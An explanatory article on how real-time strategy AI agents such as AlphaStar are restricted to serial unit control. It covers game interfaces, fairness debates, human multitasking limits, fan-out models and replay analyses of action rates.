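# Enforcing serial control of many units on AI agents in real-time strategy games

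## Units, orders and the two ways of giving them

In a real-time strategy game, each player builds an economy and an army on a shared map and commands both without taking turns. Much of the research on programs that play such games uses *StarCraft II*, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. A human player can own hundreds of units but has one mouse pointer and one screen, so they select some soldiers, tell them where to go, and then select others. A program with a direct connection to the game can send each unit its own instruction at practically the same moment. Researchers who match programs against people therefore often add interface rules that enforce *serial control*, which means the program must give its instructions one after another, each to one selected set of units. The opposite, *parallel control*, means giving many units different instructions at once, or so fast that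 the delay between them makes no difference.

### One army, two attacks

Suppose a player has thirty soldiers fighting in the middle of the map, twelve of them close to death, when an enemy transport lands troops beside the workers at the player's home base.

A person first has to notice the landing, usually from dots on the minimap, the small overview map in a corner of the screen. The main view still shows the fight. The player drags a box around the soldiers there, presses the key for "move" and clicks on the ground behind them. The player then clicks on the minimap to bring the view to the base, drags a second box around the workers and sends them away. Next, the player presses 2 to select six guards, presses the attack key and clicks on the intruders. Meanwhile, the thirty soldiers keep carrying out their last order. Pulling back all thirty was crude, since eighteen could have gone on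 shooting, but picking the twelve hurt ones out of a moving crowd would have taken too long. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), which presents a test of language models on StarCraft II, lists "multi-tasking across multiple fronts" among the things that combat in the game relies on.

A program can use the *raw interface*, the game's direct channel for software. It receives the position and health of every unit its side can currently observe, anywhere on the map, and sends back a list of instructions that specify units by identifier. One list can pull each of the twelve hurt soldiers back to a separate spot, have the other eighteen fire on chosen enemies, scatter the workers and send in the guards. The program doesn't need to drag a selection box or move the view. The game advances about 22 steps a second, and a program can send the whole list within one step.

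A *unit* is one soldier, vehicle, worker or building that a player can command. An *order* is one instruction to one or more units, made up of an action type and usually a target. The *selection* is the set of units that the next order will reach, and a *control group* is a selection that the player has saved and can recall with one key. According to sc2reader's *Game Events*, part of the manual for a library that reads recorded games, Ctrl with a number saves a group, the number alone recalls it, and Shift and Ctrl with the number add to it. Recalling a group selects only the units that the player could select at that moment, so soldiers inside a transport are left out even if they belong to the group.

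The *camera* is the movable view that shows one part of the map in full. A *front* is a place on the map where events require orders; the scene above has two. *Micro-management*, or *micro*, is the detailed control of single units, mostly in combat. Players contrast it with *macro*, which is managing the economy and production.

Players measure their pace in *actions per minute* (APM). StarCraft II's counter counts an order with a target as two actions, and an order without a target, a selection or a control-group key as one. It doesn't count camera movement. *Effective APM* leaves out repeated or empty actions. If a player flicks between control groups five times before ordering a move, the flicking adds five actions to APM but only one to effective APM. According to Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), people typically reach 30 to 300 APM in *StarCraft II*, and professionals often spike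 above 500. To move the twelve hurt soldiers, a person would need twelve selections and twelve move orders, which count as 36 actions. At 300 APM these take about seven seconds, or some 160 steps of the game, while the program needs one step.

### What a program can connect to

*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020) defines an interface as the protocol through which an agent receives observations of a game and sends actions back. StarCraft II has three interfaces for software. The *rendered interface* provides the image a person would see on the monitor. *Feature layers* simplify that image into a stack of coarse grids viewed from directly above, each showing one property, such as unit type, owner or remaining health. One set of grids covers the area under the camera in detail, and another covers the whole map roughly, as the minimap does. The *raw interface* provides a list of units instead of an image.

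The interfaces also differ in what a program can command. Opanowicz (2021) explains in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* that a program using the rendered picture or the feature layers can send only commands that a human player could also give. The raw interface accepts orders for any subset of units anywhere on the map. It has no selection or camera, because each order includes the identifiers of the units it is for.

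PySC2, a Python library that DeepMind published in 2017 together with Blizzard's programming interface, requires a program to select units before giving them orders, as a human player does. Vinyals and colleagues built its action space from about 300 functions that mirror the mouse and keyboard. One function selects everything inside a rectangle defined by two corners. Another moves the selected units to a point on the screen. A person who sends units across the map presses M, perhaps holds Shift to queue the order, and clicks, but PySC2 combines these steps into a single action.

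Vinyals and colleagues gave three reasons for this design. Learning from recordings of human games is simpler because the program's actions correspond to what people did. Agents do not need the superhuman number of actions per minute (APM) that earlier research environments had required to instruct each unit separately. Blizzard also designed the game for this interface, so dividing effort between strategy, economy and army is part of what makes it interesting. Their own test agents acted once every eight game steps, equivalent to about 180 APM, which they considered reasonable for an intermediate player.

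Both ways of connecting a program remain in use. In the older *StarCraft: Brood War*, BWAPI lets an agent interact with the game directly, and *NeuroPAL* (2025) describes it as the most widely used interface between AI and that game. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave current language models one hour each to write a Brood War program using BWAPI. The program written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. All of these programs had the same direct access to their units, so the gap must come from how they used it.

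Other recent agents work from the screen, as a person does. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that receives video frames and operates a keyboard and mouse, with no access to hidden game-state data. *GameWorld* (2026) allows such agents exactly one keyboard or mouse action per response, though a key combination counts as one. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test on *League of Legends*, an agent may return several actions at once, but the game keeps running while the model responds, and an enemy may have moved by the time the click arrives. Agents with a single pointer and this kind of delay hardly need a further rule against parallel control, but such rules matter for fast programs on a direct channel.

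AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is the best-documented case of such a program. The December 2018 version, which beat two professional players, used the raw interface without a camera. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, compares this to playing with a zoomed-out view of the game. The October 2019 version had to move a camera and obey a stricter cap on its rate of actions. It played all three of the game's races, up from one, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, according to a second DeepMind announcement, also cited as *AlphaStar* (2019). This version still ran on the raw interface, and DeepMind added the human-like limits as rules that restrict only what their wording covers.

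### Speed, precision and breadth

A program on a direct channel may have three advantages over a person. *Speed* is how soon it reacts and how many orders it gives per second. *Precision* is how accurately it targets the right soldier in a crowd or the right point on the ground, without mouse slips. *Breadth* is how many units act on different orders at the same time.

A program can have any of these without the others. One that sends twenty orders a second to a single tank is fast but has no breadth, while one that sends a message only every two seconds is slow but very broad if each message moves forty units to forty different places. Average APM is therefore weak evidence about breadth. AlphaStar averaged around 280 APM in its first matches against professionals, lower than either opponent, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues,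 2019) recounts that the main criticism of it was still that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. DeepMind conceded that the program's actions might be more precise than a person's and that its bursts of effective APM sometimes exceeded those of both professionals.

Canaan and colleagues describe a similar complaint about OpenAI Five, a program for the team game *Dota 2*. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a human's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when it interrupted spells and combined several heroes' powers in a way that seemed impossible for people.

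Serial control limits breadth, meaning how many units a program can direct at once, but a program can use speed and precision to get around that limit. If it issues orders one at a time but fits fifty into half a second, the army moves as though all fifty had gone out together. Requiring orders to be issued one at a time therefore achieves little unless each order is also made to take time. Precision helps the program less than speed does. A program that can select exactly the twelve hurt soldiers out of thirty in one action can pull them back with a single order, while a person might need up to twelve separate clicks to select them first.

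### Why restrain breadth at all

The most common reason is to make the match fair. Canaan and colleagues start from the ordinary idea that a contest is unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not matter. Chess would be unfair if players' starting pieces depended on how much weight they could lift, but it is fair for weightlifting to favour the strong. Judging fairness therefore requires first deciding what belongs to the game. For this they borrow the phrase "the essence of the game" from researchers planning football matches between robots and people, who want rules that preserve this essence so that a win for the robots would count as a win at football.

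StarCraft is an awkward case for this test because quick hands are part of the game, and nobody slows down a professional who clicks faster than the rest. But even the fastest professional gives orders through one pointer, so no amount of practice would let a person move forty units separately at the same instant, as a program can.

Canaan and colleagues sort the possible sources of unfairness into seven dimensions: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Breadth belongs to output, which covers how a player can act on the game. In contests between people, organisers usually regulate input and output, for example with weight classes, and treat differences in the other dimensions as part of a player's skill. A limit on breadth therefore follows existing custom, but it cannot make the whole match fair. Each agent in AlphaStar's first training run had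 played up to 200 years of StarCraft, an advantage in experience that no interface rule can remove. Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a human. They also warn that taking likeness as far as insisting on a robot arm at a physical keyboard would distract researchers from the problems that make games worth studying.

Choi, one of AlphaStar's developers, treats fairness as a proxy for working on the right problems. Chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if a program has unlimited time, and a problem of writing fast code, with hardly any room for planning, if it has only a microsecond per game. The rules are the same in both cases, but the contest measures different abilities. Similarly, if a StarCraft program wins its battles by handling every soldier separately, the result reveals little about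 its judgement of when to fight or where to expand. But controlling many units at once does not win games by itself. Choi notes that some earlier programs issued tens of thousands of distinct actions per minute and that none had beaten even strong casual players.

Another reason is that Blizzard designed StarCraft for players with human reaction times and human hands. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, says that removing those constraints "changes the nature of the game" and that superhuman capabilities invalidate certain strategies. For instance, a weapon that damages everything within a small circle is worth having only if the enemy cannot scatter thirty soldiers, each in its own direction, before the shot lands.

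These reasons call for different limits. For a fair match, a program should have about as much control as its opponent. For a test of decisions, a limit far below human ability would work just as well, as long as both sides played under it. Preserving balance requires only that no unit become much stronger or weaker than the game's designers intended. AlphaStar's developers did not derive their limits from any one of these aims. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers, and they chose the match conditions in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. One of those professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, judged that the 2019 version had excellent and precise control but did not feel superhuman. His expert impression does not measure how many units the program could direct at once.

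### The case for leaving machines unrestrained

Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, argue that the human interface could be an artificial limitation for an AI system. Games have cameras and hotkeys because human eyes take in only so much and human hands are slow, but a machine can observe the entire map and give orders to every unit individually. Their own research environment, built on a small and simple strategy game, shows the agent the whole map and requires a separate order for each unit. They grant that PySC2's approach makes it easier to imitate human play and fairer to compare AI systems with people.

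Canaan and colleagues also partly agree with this side. They write that many actions per minute can seem unfair in a game but could be extremely desirable in practical problems that call for frequent action on more information than people can process. They cite an essay in which Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar's unit control on similar grounds. Huang argued that if the research is meant to help with complex real-world problems, it is good that the agent finds a strategy that uses its advantages so fully.

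This is a sound argument against limits if a project aims for the strongest possible play. But developers accept limits so that a win over a professional can be evidence of better judgement, and the argument does not show that a win without limits is such evidence.

Controlling every unit separately can also leave the agent with more to learn. Huang and colleagues explain that gathering resources through PySC2 takes two actions: selecting an area with workers in it, then sending them to the resources. The game's built-in routines find the path, bring each load to the nearest base and repeat the trip until a new order arrives. In Gym-μRTS, the agent must tell each worker to move north by one cell, or to harvest from the cell next to it, and must learn from scratch everything those routines would have done. StarCraft II's raw interface avoids this problem because its units accept separate orders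 and keep their automatic behaviour.

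## How many fronts people and unrestricted programs can handle

A person fighting on two fronts in StarCraft has to alternate between them, partly because the game provides only one pointer and one view. Extra pointers would be of limited help, because people also make decisions one at a time.

### Two decisions at once

Psychologists study this limit with pairs of simple tasks. A participant might hear a tone and press one of two keys depending on whether it is low or high, then a moment later see a letter and press one of two other keys depending on which letter it is. The closer together the two signals come, the longer the second response takes. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* describes a common explanation, which divides each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response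 and carrying it out. On this account, people can select only one response at a time, so they can't start selecting the second until they have selected the first.

Suppose a person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive a signal, 300 to select a response and 100 to carry it out, and a second signal comes 100 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived the second signal by 200 milliseconds, but is busy selecting the first response until 400 and can't start selecting the second until then. The second response comes at 800 milliseconds, 700 after its signal instead of the usual 500.

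Measured delays are this long or longer. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even pressing a button in response to a signal can delay a second response by half a second (about 11 steps of StarCraft II) or more. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* gives a delay of several hundred milliseconds and calls the bottleneck "virtually invincible". Deciding where to send an army is harder than judging a tone, but the laboratory tasks don't show how long a professional needs for it.

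A player also has to keep track of the units. In a typical tracking experiment, 6 to 12 identical circles appear on a screen, a few flash to mark them as targets, and then all of them move. Afterwards the participant says whether a particular circle was a target. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* puts the usual limit at about four targets, or fewer if the circles are crowded or fast. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* gives a wider range, from eight or nine slow objects to perhaps only one at high speed.

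Thirty soldiers of one type in a fight look identical, crowd together and move fast. Even a player with time to order twelve hurt ones back separately would struggle to remember which had already received the order. Thinking in squads helps. *Design guidelines* applies the limit of three or four to clusters as well as to single objects, so a player who follows four squads covers far more soldiers than one who follows four individuals, but usually gives everyone in a squad the same order.

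### What recorded games show

StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, a file that lists every command and every movement of the view with its time. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning* (Thompson, Blair and colleagues, 2013) used replays to compare 3,360 players at seven skill levels. Most were volunteers from online communities who sent in one game each. They ranged from Bronze, the lowest league, to Masters. The study also included 55 games that professionals played in a major 2011 tournament.

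The researchers divided each game by where the player was looking. They counted one *perception-action cycle* each time the view stayed on one place for about 230 milliseconds or more and the player acted before moving it. These cycles filled about 87% of playing time. Bronze players typically spent five seconds on a cycle and performed a little more than four actions in it. Professionals took about half as long. The number of actions per cycle was fairly stable across skill levels, so better players mostly differed in making shorter visits to each place.

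A professional who cycled through four fronts, spending two and a half seconds on each, would return to the first after roughly ten seconds, having left its units unattended for seven and a half. A Bronze player, spending five seconds on each, would take roughly twenty seconds and leave each front unattended for fifteen.

Players can also command units outside the view, so counting cycles underestimates how many places they affect. Across the whole sample, players recalled a control group about 23 times a minute and used four or five different groups in a game. They gave roughly two orders a minute by right-clicking on the minimap, and one attack order there every two minutes. But the minimap is too small for precise targeting, and recalling a group lets a player command the whole group without seeing what is happening to it. Players therefore still have to move the view to units that need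 individual attention.

Players might get around the limit by practising parts of the game until they become automatic. The 2013 data offer some evidence for this. How quickly players built workers helped to tell the lower leagues apart, but it no longer separated Diamond players from professionals, who are two levels higher. The researchers suggest that players have automated building workers by the time they reach Diamond, which leaves them more attention for the rest of the game.

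*Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* (Thompson, McColeman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether experts are fast because they have practised fixed sequences of actions until they can perform each one as a single unit. If so, these sequences should make up more of an expert's play, and they should be quicker than the same actions done separately. Across 3,385 games, better players used a larger variety of sequences that occurred more often than chance would predict. But the share of actions belonging to such sequences hardly changed with skill, and the sequences saved little or no time. Better players were faster at everything. This suggests that practised players still take turns between tasks, but do so faster.

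The delay between moving the view and taking the first action there was one of the best indicators of skill. In the 2013 comparison, it best distinguished Gold from Diamond players and Platinum from Masters players, though total APM and the use of control groups better separated professionals from Diamond players. *Over the Hill at 24* (Thompson, Blair and Henrey, 2014) counted about 300 of these look-then-act cycles in a typical game and found that the delay starts to lengthen at around age 24, with a plausible range from 20 to 29. More skilled players slowed down just as much as others.

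*Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) used the same delay to follow 107 players through 81,655 games. The players largely kept their performance after a 2013 expansion added seven new units, which suggests that the delay reflects more than familiarity with particular units. All of these studies are observational, though, and replays record the camera's position but not where the player was looking or what they were thinking about.

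### Fan-out: one operator, several robots

Researchers who work on remote-controlled robots have a similar problem, and they have a formula for it. They call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate the *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

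*Neglect time* is how long the operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can handle while the first one is on its own, and adding 1 counts the first robot.

If the player commands squads of soldiers instead of robots, and each squad can act alone for eight seconds before it needs two seconds of the player's attention, the fan-out is 8 / 2 + 1 = 5. The player attends to squad A from second 0 to second 2, then to squads B, C, D and E for two seconds each, and returns to A at second 10, just as its eight seconds run out. With a sixth squad, every squad would wait two seconds too long.

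In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich explain neglect time with a robot that drives in a set compass direction until it hits a tree or a rock. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it stops and the less time it can spend unsupervised. Enemy soldiers have the same effect in StarCraft. Workers repeat their trips for minutes without new orders, and a squad marching through empty country needs no orders until it arrives. In a close fight, the same squad may need new orders every second. With a neglect time of one second and an interaction time of two seconds, the fan-out drops to 1.5, so the player can't handle even two such fights acceptably.

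If one visit to a front counts as one interaction, the telemetry provides a rough estimate of interaction time. With ten seconds of neglect time, a professional who needs two and a half seconds per visit has a fan-out of 5, and a Bronze player who needs five seconds has a fan-out of 3. These estimates are optimistic because players often leave a front before doing everything needed there.

The formula itself is also optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell point out that a robot may have to wait before the operator even begins to help it. It may be in a queue behind another robot, or the operator may not have noticed that anything is wrong, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

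fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each squad in the first example also waits two seconds on average, the result falls from 5 to 8 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation where one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed a problem. Even with a highly automated system, where the operator only had to step in when something went wrong, the prediction fell by 36%.

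They also cite earlier studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The player in the example would reach 70% with three and a half squads and 100% with five, the theoretical maximum.

The model treats the vehicles as identical and independent, but fronts in StarCraft are neither, because an opponent can choose when to attack. The opponent can deliberately create a queue by attacking two bases in the same second, and the player may not notice an attack at the edge of the map while watching a large battle. Waiting times are therefore longer than if problems arose at random.

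In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a slightly different version of the formula. They divide a robot's *activity time*, the time for which it works effectively after an instruction, by the interaction time. The difference matters when the robot works while the operator is steering it. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering and can't go on safely for long without the driver, so its activity time is hardly longer than its interaction time. The result is close to one, which fits the fact that nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot that needs a day of setup and then runs for months has an activity time far longer than its interaction time, so its result is much higher.

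Olsen and Wood also divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part of that time when there are several robots. If the same is true in StarCraft, faster clicking alone would not let people handle many more fronts, because they would still have to notice problems and recall what was happening on each front. Entering commands probably takes a larger share of the time in StarCraft than in their search-and-rescue simulations, because a fight may call for a dozen separate clicks.

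More recent work suggests that people also fall short of these estimates because they misjudge how long a robot can manage without help. According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), an operator who misjudges this time achieves a lower fan-out than the robot's abilities would allow, and the shortfall grows with the size of the misjudgement. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

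### What a program can do without limits

A program on the raw interface needs almost no interaction time. If it dealt with the fronts one at a time, spending a whole game step (1/22 of a second) on each, and each front could go one second without new orders, the formula would give 1 / (1/22) + 1 = 23 fronts. The formula doesn't limit a program that puts the orders for every front into one list, because that program handles all the fronts at once, though it still has to compute good orders for all of them.

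Most StarCraft bots before AlphaStar sustained thousands or tens of thousands of APM, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement. At 10,000 APM, a bot performs seven or eight actions in every step of the game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) notes that simple bots had for years controlled dozens of soldiers individually in combat, with results that no human could match.

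The benefit of this kind of control is clearest against siege tanks, whose shots damage everything in a small circle. Zerglings are fast soldiers that have to get close to attack, so a pack running at a line of tanks normally suffers heavy losses on the way. A script called Automaton 2000 became well known among players for steering each zergling individually. When a tank fired, the script moved nearby zerglings away from the targeted zergling so that the shot hit as few of them as possible.

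Suppose each shot kills six zerglings in a tight pack, so ten shots kill sixty out of a hundred. If the script moves the target's five neighbours away each time, the same ten shots kill only ten, and ninety zerglings reach the tanks. The army's size and weapons are the same in both cases. A person would have to select and move fifty zerglings separately to do this, which the game counts as 150 actions, or thirty seconds of work at 300 APM. Each zergling would also have to move before the shot meant for its neighbour.

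Such a script only helps within a single fight. It doesn't choose when to attack, and a player who expected it could build something other than tanks. But a program that also plays the rest of the game competently can win fights that its opponent should have won, given the size and type of the armies. Some people suspected AlphaStar of winning this way.

### Ten wins in December 2018

AlphaStar played two five-game series that month, and DeepMind kept the results secret until January. On 12 December it won all five games against TLO, who specialised in the Zerg race but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. On 19 December, after another week of training, it won all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind described as one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

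AlphaStar was a set of agents trained together, and a different agent played each game. This made it hard for either human player to find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map, so the 10–0 result covers a small part of StarCraft II.

AlphaStar often built Stalkers, Protoss machines that walk and shoot from a distance. In one game against MaNa, it attacked his army with groups of Stalkers from several sides at once, withdrawing the badly damaged ones while the others kept firing. A human attacker would have had to keep moving the view from one group to another, but AlphaStar had no camera to move and could follow all of the groups and pick out the damaged Stalkers in each. Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar used its ability to control units across the map to great effect throughout the series.

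An attack like this is hard to handle for an opponent who has only one view. But a well-planned encirclement is also good strategy, and strong human players attack from several directions too. Finding out how much of AlphaStar's success came from superhuman control requires looking at what both sides did in the fights.

### Counting actions in fights

Korzekwa analysed the replays. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, the human seems to have had the advantage in overall speed. MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute (APM) and AlphaStar 180. Over their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached 615 APM and AlphaStar 495.

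The two peaks consisted of very different actions. MaNa's came early in the game, when there was little to do, and he was switching back and forth between the control groups for his workers and his main building, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's came near the end, in the fight that probably decided the game. It was moving its soldiers into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrating fire on his most vulnerable soldiers, lifting others off the ground with a special ability, and performing a few actions at its own base.

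Korzekwa also tested on himself how much meaningless actions can distort the APM count. He averaged 50 APM in a normal game against the built-in opponent, and 130 in another game where he clicked and switched groups as often as he could for no reason. He judged that the two games went about equally well.

To find out how fast people are in combat, Korzekwa asked players on the StarCraft section of Reddit which professionals they considered exceptionally fast, then collected tournament replays of those players. He used 15 of the 51 files. He left out files that no longer opened and those that repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races, and he stopped once he seemed to have enough data. A replay-analysis program gave the APM for each five-second stretch. He noted each player's three highest peaks and watched the game to see whether the player was mainly fighting during them. He also added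 two to four five-second stretches of combat for each player.

Outside combat, the professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. Korzekwa found that in the highest combat peaks, players had mixed their combat orders with repeated clicks or orders to produce new soldiers. He couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM with combat orders alone. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215, the lowest he found for a winner.

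A burst by Serral, one of the world's best players, shows why APM peaks so high outside combat. He performed 100 actions in ten seconds (600 APM), about a third of them by holding down a key to turn a batch of larvae into soldiers. Fitting this smoothly into a game takes years of practice, but it doesn't require a precise click for each action.

AlphaStar was faster in combat than any of the professionals. Across its wins against MaNa, its lowest five-second peak was just under 500 APM. Korzekwa found 14 times when it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six when it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. A player makes about 42 actions in five seconds at 500 APM, compared with 25 at 300 APM. AlphaStar also wasted no actions on repeated clicks or switching between control groups.

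AlphaStar seemed to save a large share of its permitted actions for moments when they could destroy enemy soldiers. DeepMind had limited how many actions the program could take in a given time, but the limits still allowed these bursts. MaNa spread his actions more evenly and made many of them just to keep his hands moving.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed was a large enough advantage to have substantially affected the outcome, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it. He was less sure of the second conclusion because replays don't show how the same agent would have played at a human pace.

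His method has several weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. Fifteen games are a small sample, and the players were those Reddit users remembered as fast. He decided by eye what counted as combat, and he isn't an expert player. The software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, a large error when the windows are five seconds long. A different window length would also have produced different peaks.

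None of these problems obviously favours one side. Choosing exceptionally fast players should, if anything, have raised the human figures. The gap between 200–350 and nearly 500 is also too large for some misplaced events to explain. The finding that AlphaStar was faster in fights is therefore fairly solid, but the exact human limit is much less certain.

### DeepMind's averages and context switches

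DeepMind had taken the opposite view when it announced the results. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These figures are higher than Korzekwa's for the second game, probably because DeepMind included all the games and counted actions differently. DeepMind also reported that AlphaStar "switched context" about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals, and argued that the program seemed to focus on one thing at a time even without a camera. It added that a later version with a camera was almost as strong in internal tests, and attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or the raw interface.

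The averages are weak evidence for this. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys and a particular way of regrouping units. MaNa's flicking between control groups also raised his average. Even if empty actions were removed, an average would cover the whole game, including long stretches when hardly any orders are urgent, so it would not show what happened in a ten-second fight.

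The number of context switches seems more relevant, since it concerns attention. Thirty a minute is one every two seconds, close to the two and a half seconds professionals spend on a perception-action cycle. But DeepMind didn't define a context. If it is an area of the map, Stalkers attacking from three sides of one battle might all be in the same context. If it is a set of selected units, MaNa switched context every time he flicked between his workers and his main building.

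Even with a clear definition, a count of context switches would not measure how much a player does between them. A professional and a program might both alternate between two battles 30 times a minute, spending two seconds on each visit. The professional gives four orders per visit, each to a whole squad. The program gives 20 orders per visit, each to a different soldier, during the ten seconds that decide the battles, and another 20 in total over the other fifty seconds. Both give 120 orders and switch context 30 times in the minute, but in the deciding ten seconds the program gives 100 orders and the professional gives 20.

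MaNa and AlphaStar also switched views for different purposes. MaNa had to move his view to see what was happening elsewhere, and until he did, he might miss an attack too small to catch his eye on the minimap. AlphaStar didn't need to look first, so it could use each switch to give orders. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, failing to notice a problem was the largest source of delay. A player who gets a complete list of visible units avoids most of this delay, even if they move between fronts no more often than other players.

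A direct comparison of breadth would count how many units received different orders from each player during short stretches of combat, and in how many places, excluding repeated orders. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor Korzekwa's analysis includes such a count, but DeepMind released the replays of all these games, which contain the orders needed to make one.

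## Allowing one order with one target at a time

A program using the raw interface can send a different order to each of its units in one message. The most direct way to prevent this is to allow only one order per message, with one target. The October 2019 version of AlphaStar worked this way. It could still command a whole army with a single action, but every unit in that action received the same order.

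### The six fields of an action

Vinyals and colleagues list six fields that make up each AlphaStar action. The table shows how AlphaStar could fill them in to pull back the twelve hurt soldiers in the opening scene.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | One of several hundred types, such as moving, building or training | Move |
| Selected units | Any subset of the agent's own units | The twelve hurt soldiers |
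| Target | One unit, or one point on a 256 × 256 grid | A point behind the fight |
| Queued | Whether the units act at once or finish their earlier orders first | Act at once |
| Repeat | Whether to issue the action several times | No |
| Delay | How many game steps to wait before the next observation | 8 |

The action can include many units but only one target, so sending the twelve soldiers to twelve different points takes twelve actions. The repeat field doesn't reduce that number, because it only issues the same order again.

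The delay field sets how many game steps the agent waits before it acts again. A step lasts 45 milliseconds, so a delay of 8 is 360 milliseconds, close to AlphaStar's average of 370. AlphaStar chose the delay itself and sometimes waited for seconds, so it could react late to a surprise.

The agent had learned its habits from recorded human games, in which players wait somewhat longer between actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for agents that learn only from such recordings. It keeps only the game steps in which the player acted, which makes the recordings 12 times shorter, so the players acted about once every 12 steps, or roughly every half second. An agent that learns to choose shorter delays can act much more often.

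### How the network picks the units

The agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* use an improved version of AlphaStar's network. It splits the target into a unit and a point, so it makes seven choices in a fixed order: action type, delay, queued, repeat, units, target unit, target point. Each choice feeds into the next. For example, once the network has chosen to train a worker, it can use that choice to select a base instead of a soldier.

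It chooses the units with a *pointer network*, which picks items from its own input instead of from a fixed list of answers. This suits an army whose size keeps changing. The network picks one unit, takes that pick into account, and picks again, so it would select the twelve hurt soldiers one by one. Each action can include up to 64 units, so ordering a hundred zerglings would take two actions.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a StarCraft II agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent with the same limit of 64. At each pick, the network chooses either a unit or a "stop" label that ends the selection. The team first tried a faster method, in which the network decided separately for each unit whether to include it. This worked fairly well but often left out a few units that belonged in the group. Small errors add up, so a network that gets each unit right 95%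 of the time would select all of a group of 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

They also tried a network that related units only through their positions on the map. The agent mostly commanded groups of units standing close together and hardly ever controlled one or a few soldiers on their own. An interface that lets an agent command any subset of units therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will use that ability.

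The network picks units one by one internally, but the game receives the finished group in a single action. Han and colleagues call this a superhuman capability, because a person has to select units before giving the order. An earlier version of their agent had to select units in a separate step. After it learned from human games, its effective APM was about half of its total APM. With selection built into the order, the ratio rose to between 0.8 and 0.85. They considered the separate step fairer but kept the combined format. They don't report how the saved actions affected the agent's win rate.

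One AlphaStar action therefore does what takes a human at least two actions, and many more if the selected units are scattered among other units.

### What the rule blocks

In the opening scene, a program without the rule needs only one list of orders. Under the rule, the same response takes at least 15 actions: one for each of the twelve hurt soldiers, one for the other eighteen soldiers as a group, one for the workers and one for the guards. A cruder response, which sends all twelve hurt soldiers to the same retreat point, takes four actions.

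The time it needs is

time = number of different orders × time between orders

The formula doesn't include the number of units. Sixty units attacking one enemy need one order, while six units running in six directions need six.

The rule therefore hinders some tactics much more than others. Concentrating fire on a weak enemy remains as easy as before, since all the attackers have the same target. Scattering units takes longer. When the Automaton 2000 script moves five zerglings away from a tank's target, each in a different direction, it gives five different orders, which it would have to send one after another under the rule.

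### Orders that keep working

Units that receive their orders one after another can still act at the same time, because each unit keeps carrying out its order after the program has turned to something else. For example, if the program sends one squad north and then another south, both will be marching at once.

A sample game state in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* shows how much can go on without new orders. Four Zealots and a Stalker are attacking two enemy buildings, 17 workers are gathering resources, and two Gateways, the buildings that produce Protoss soldiers, have four Stalkers and two Zealots queued. The agent can leave all of this alone and deal with the two idle soldiers.

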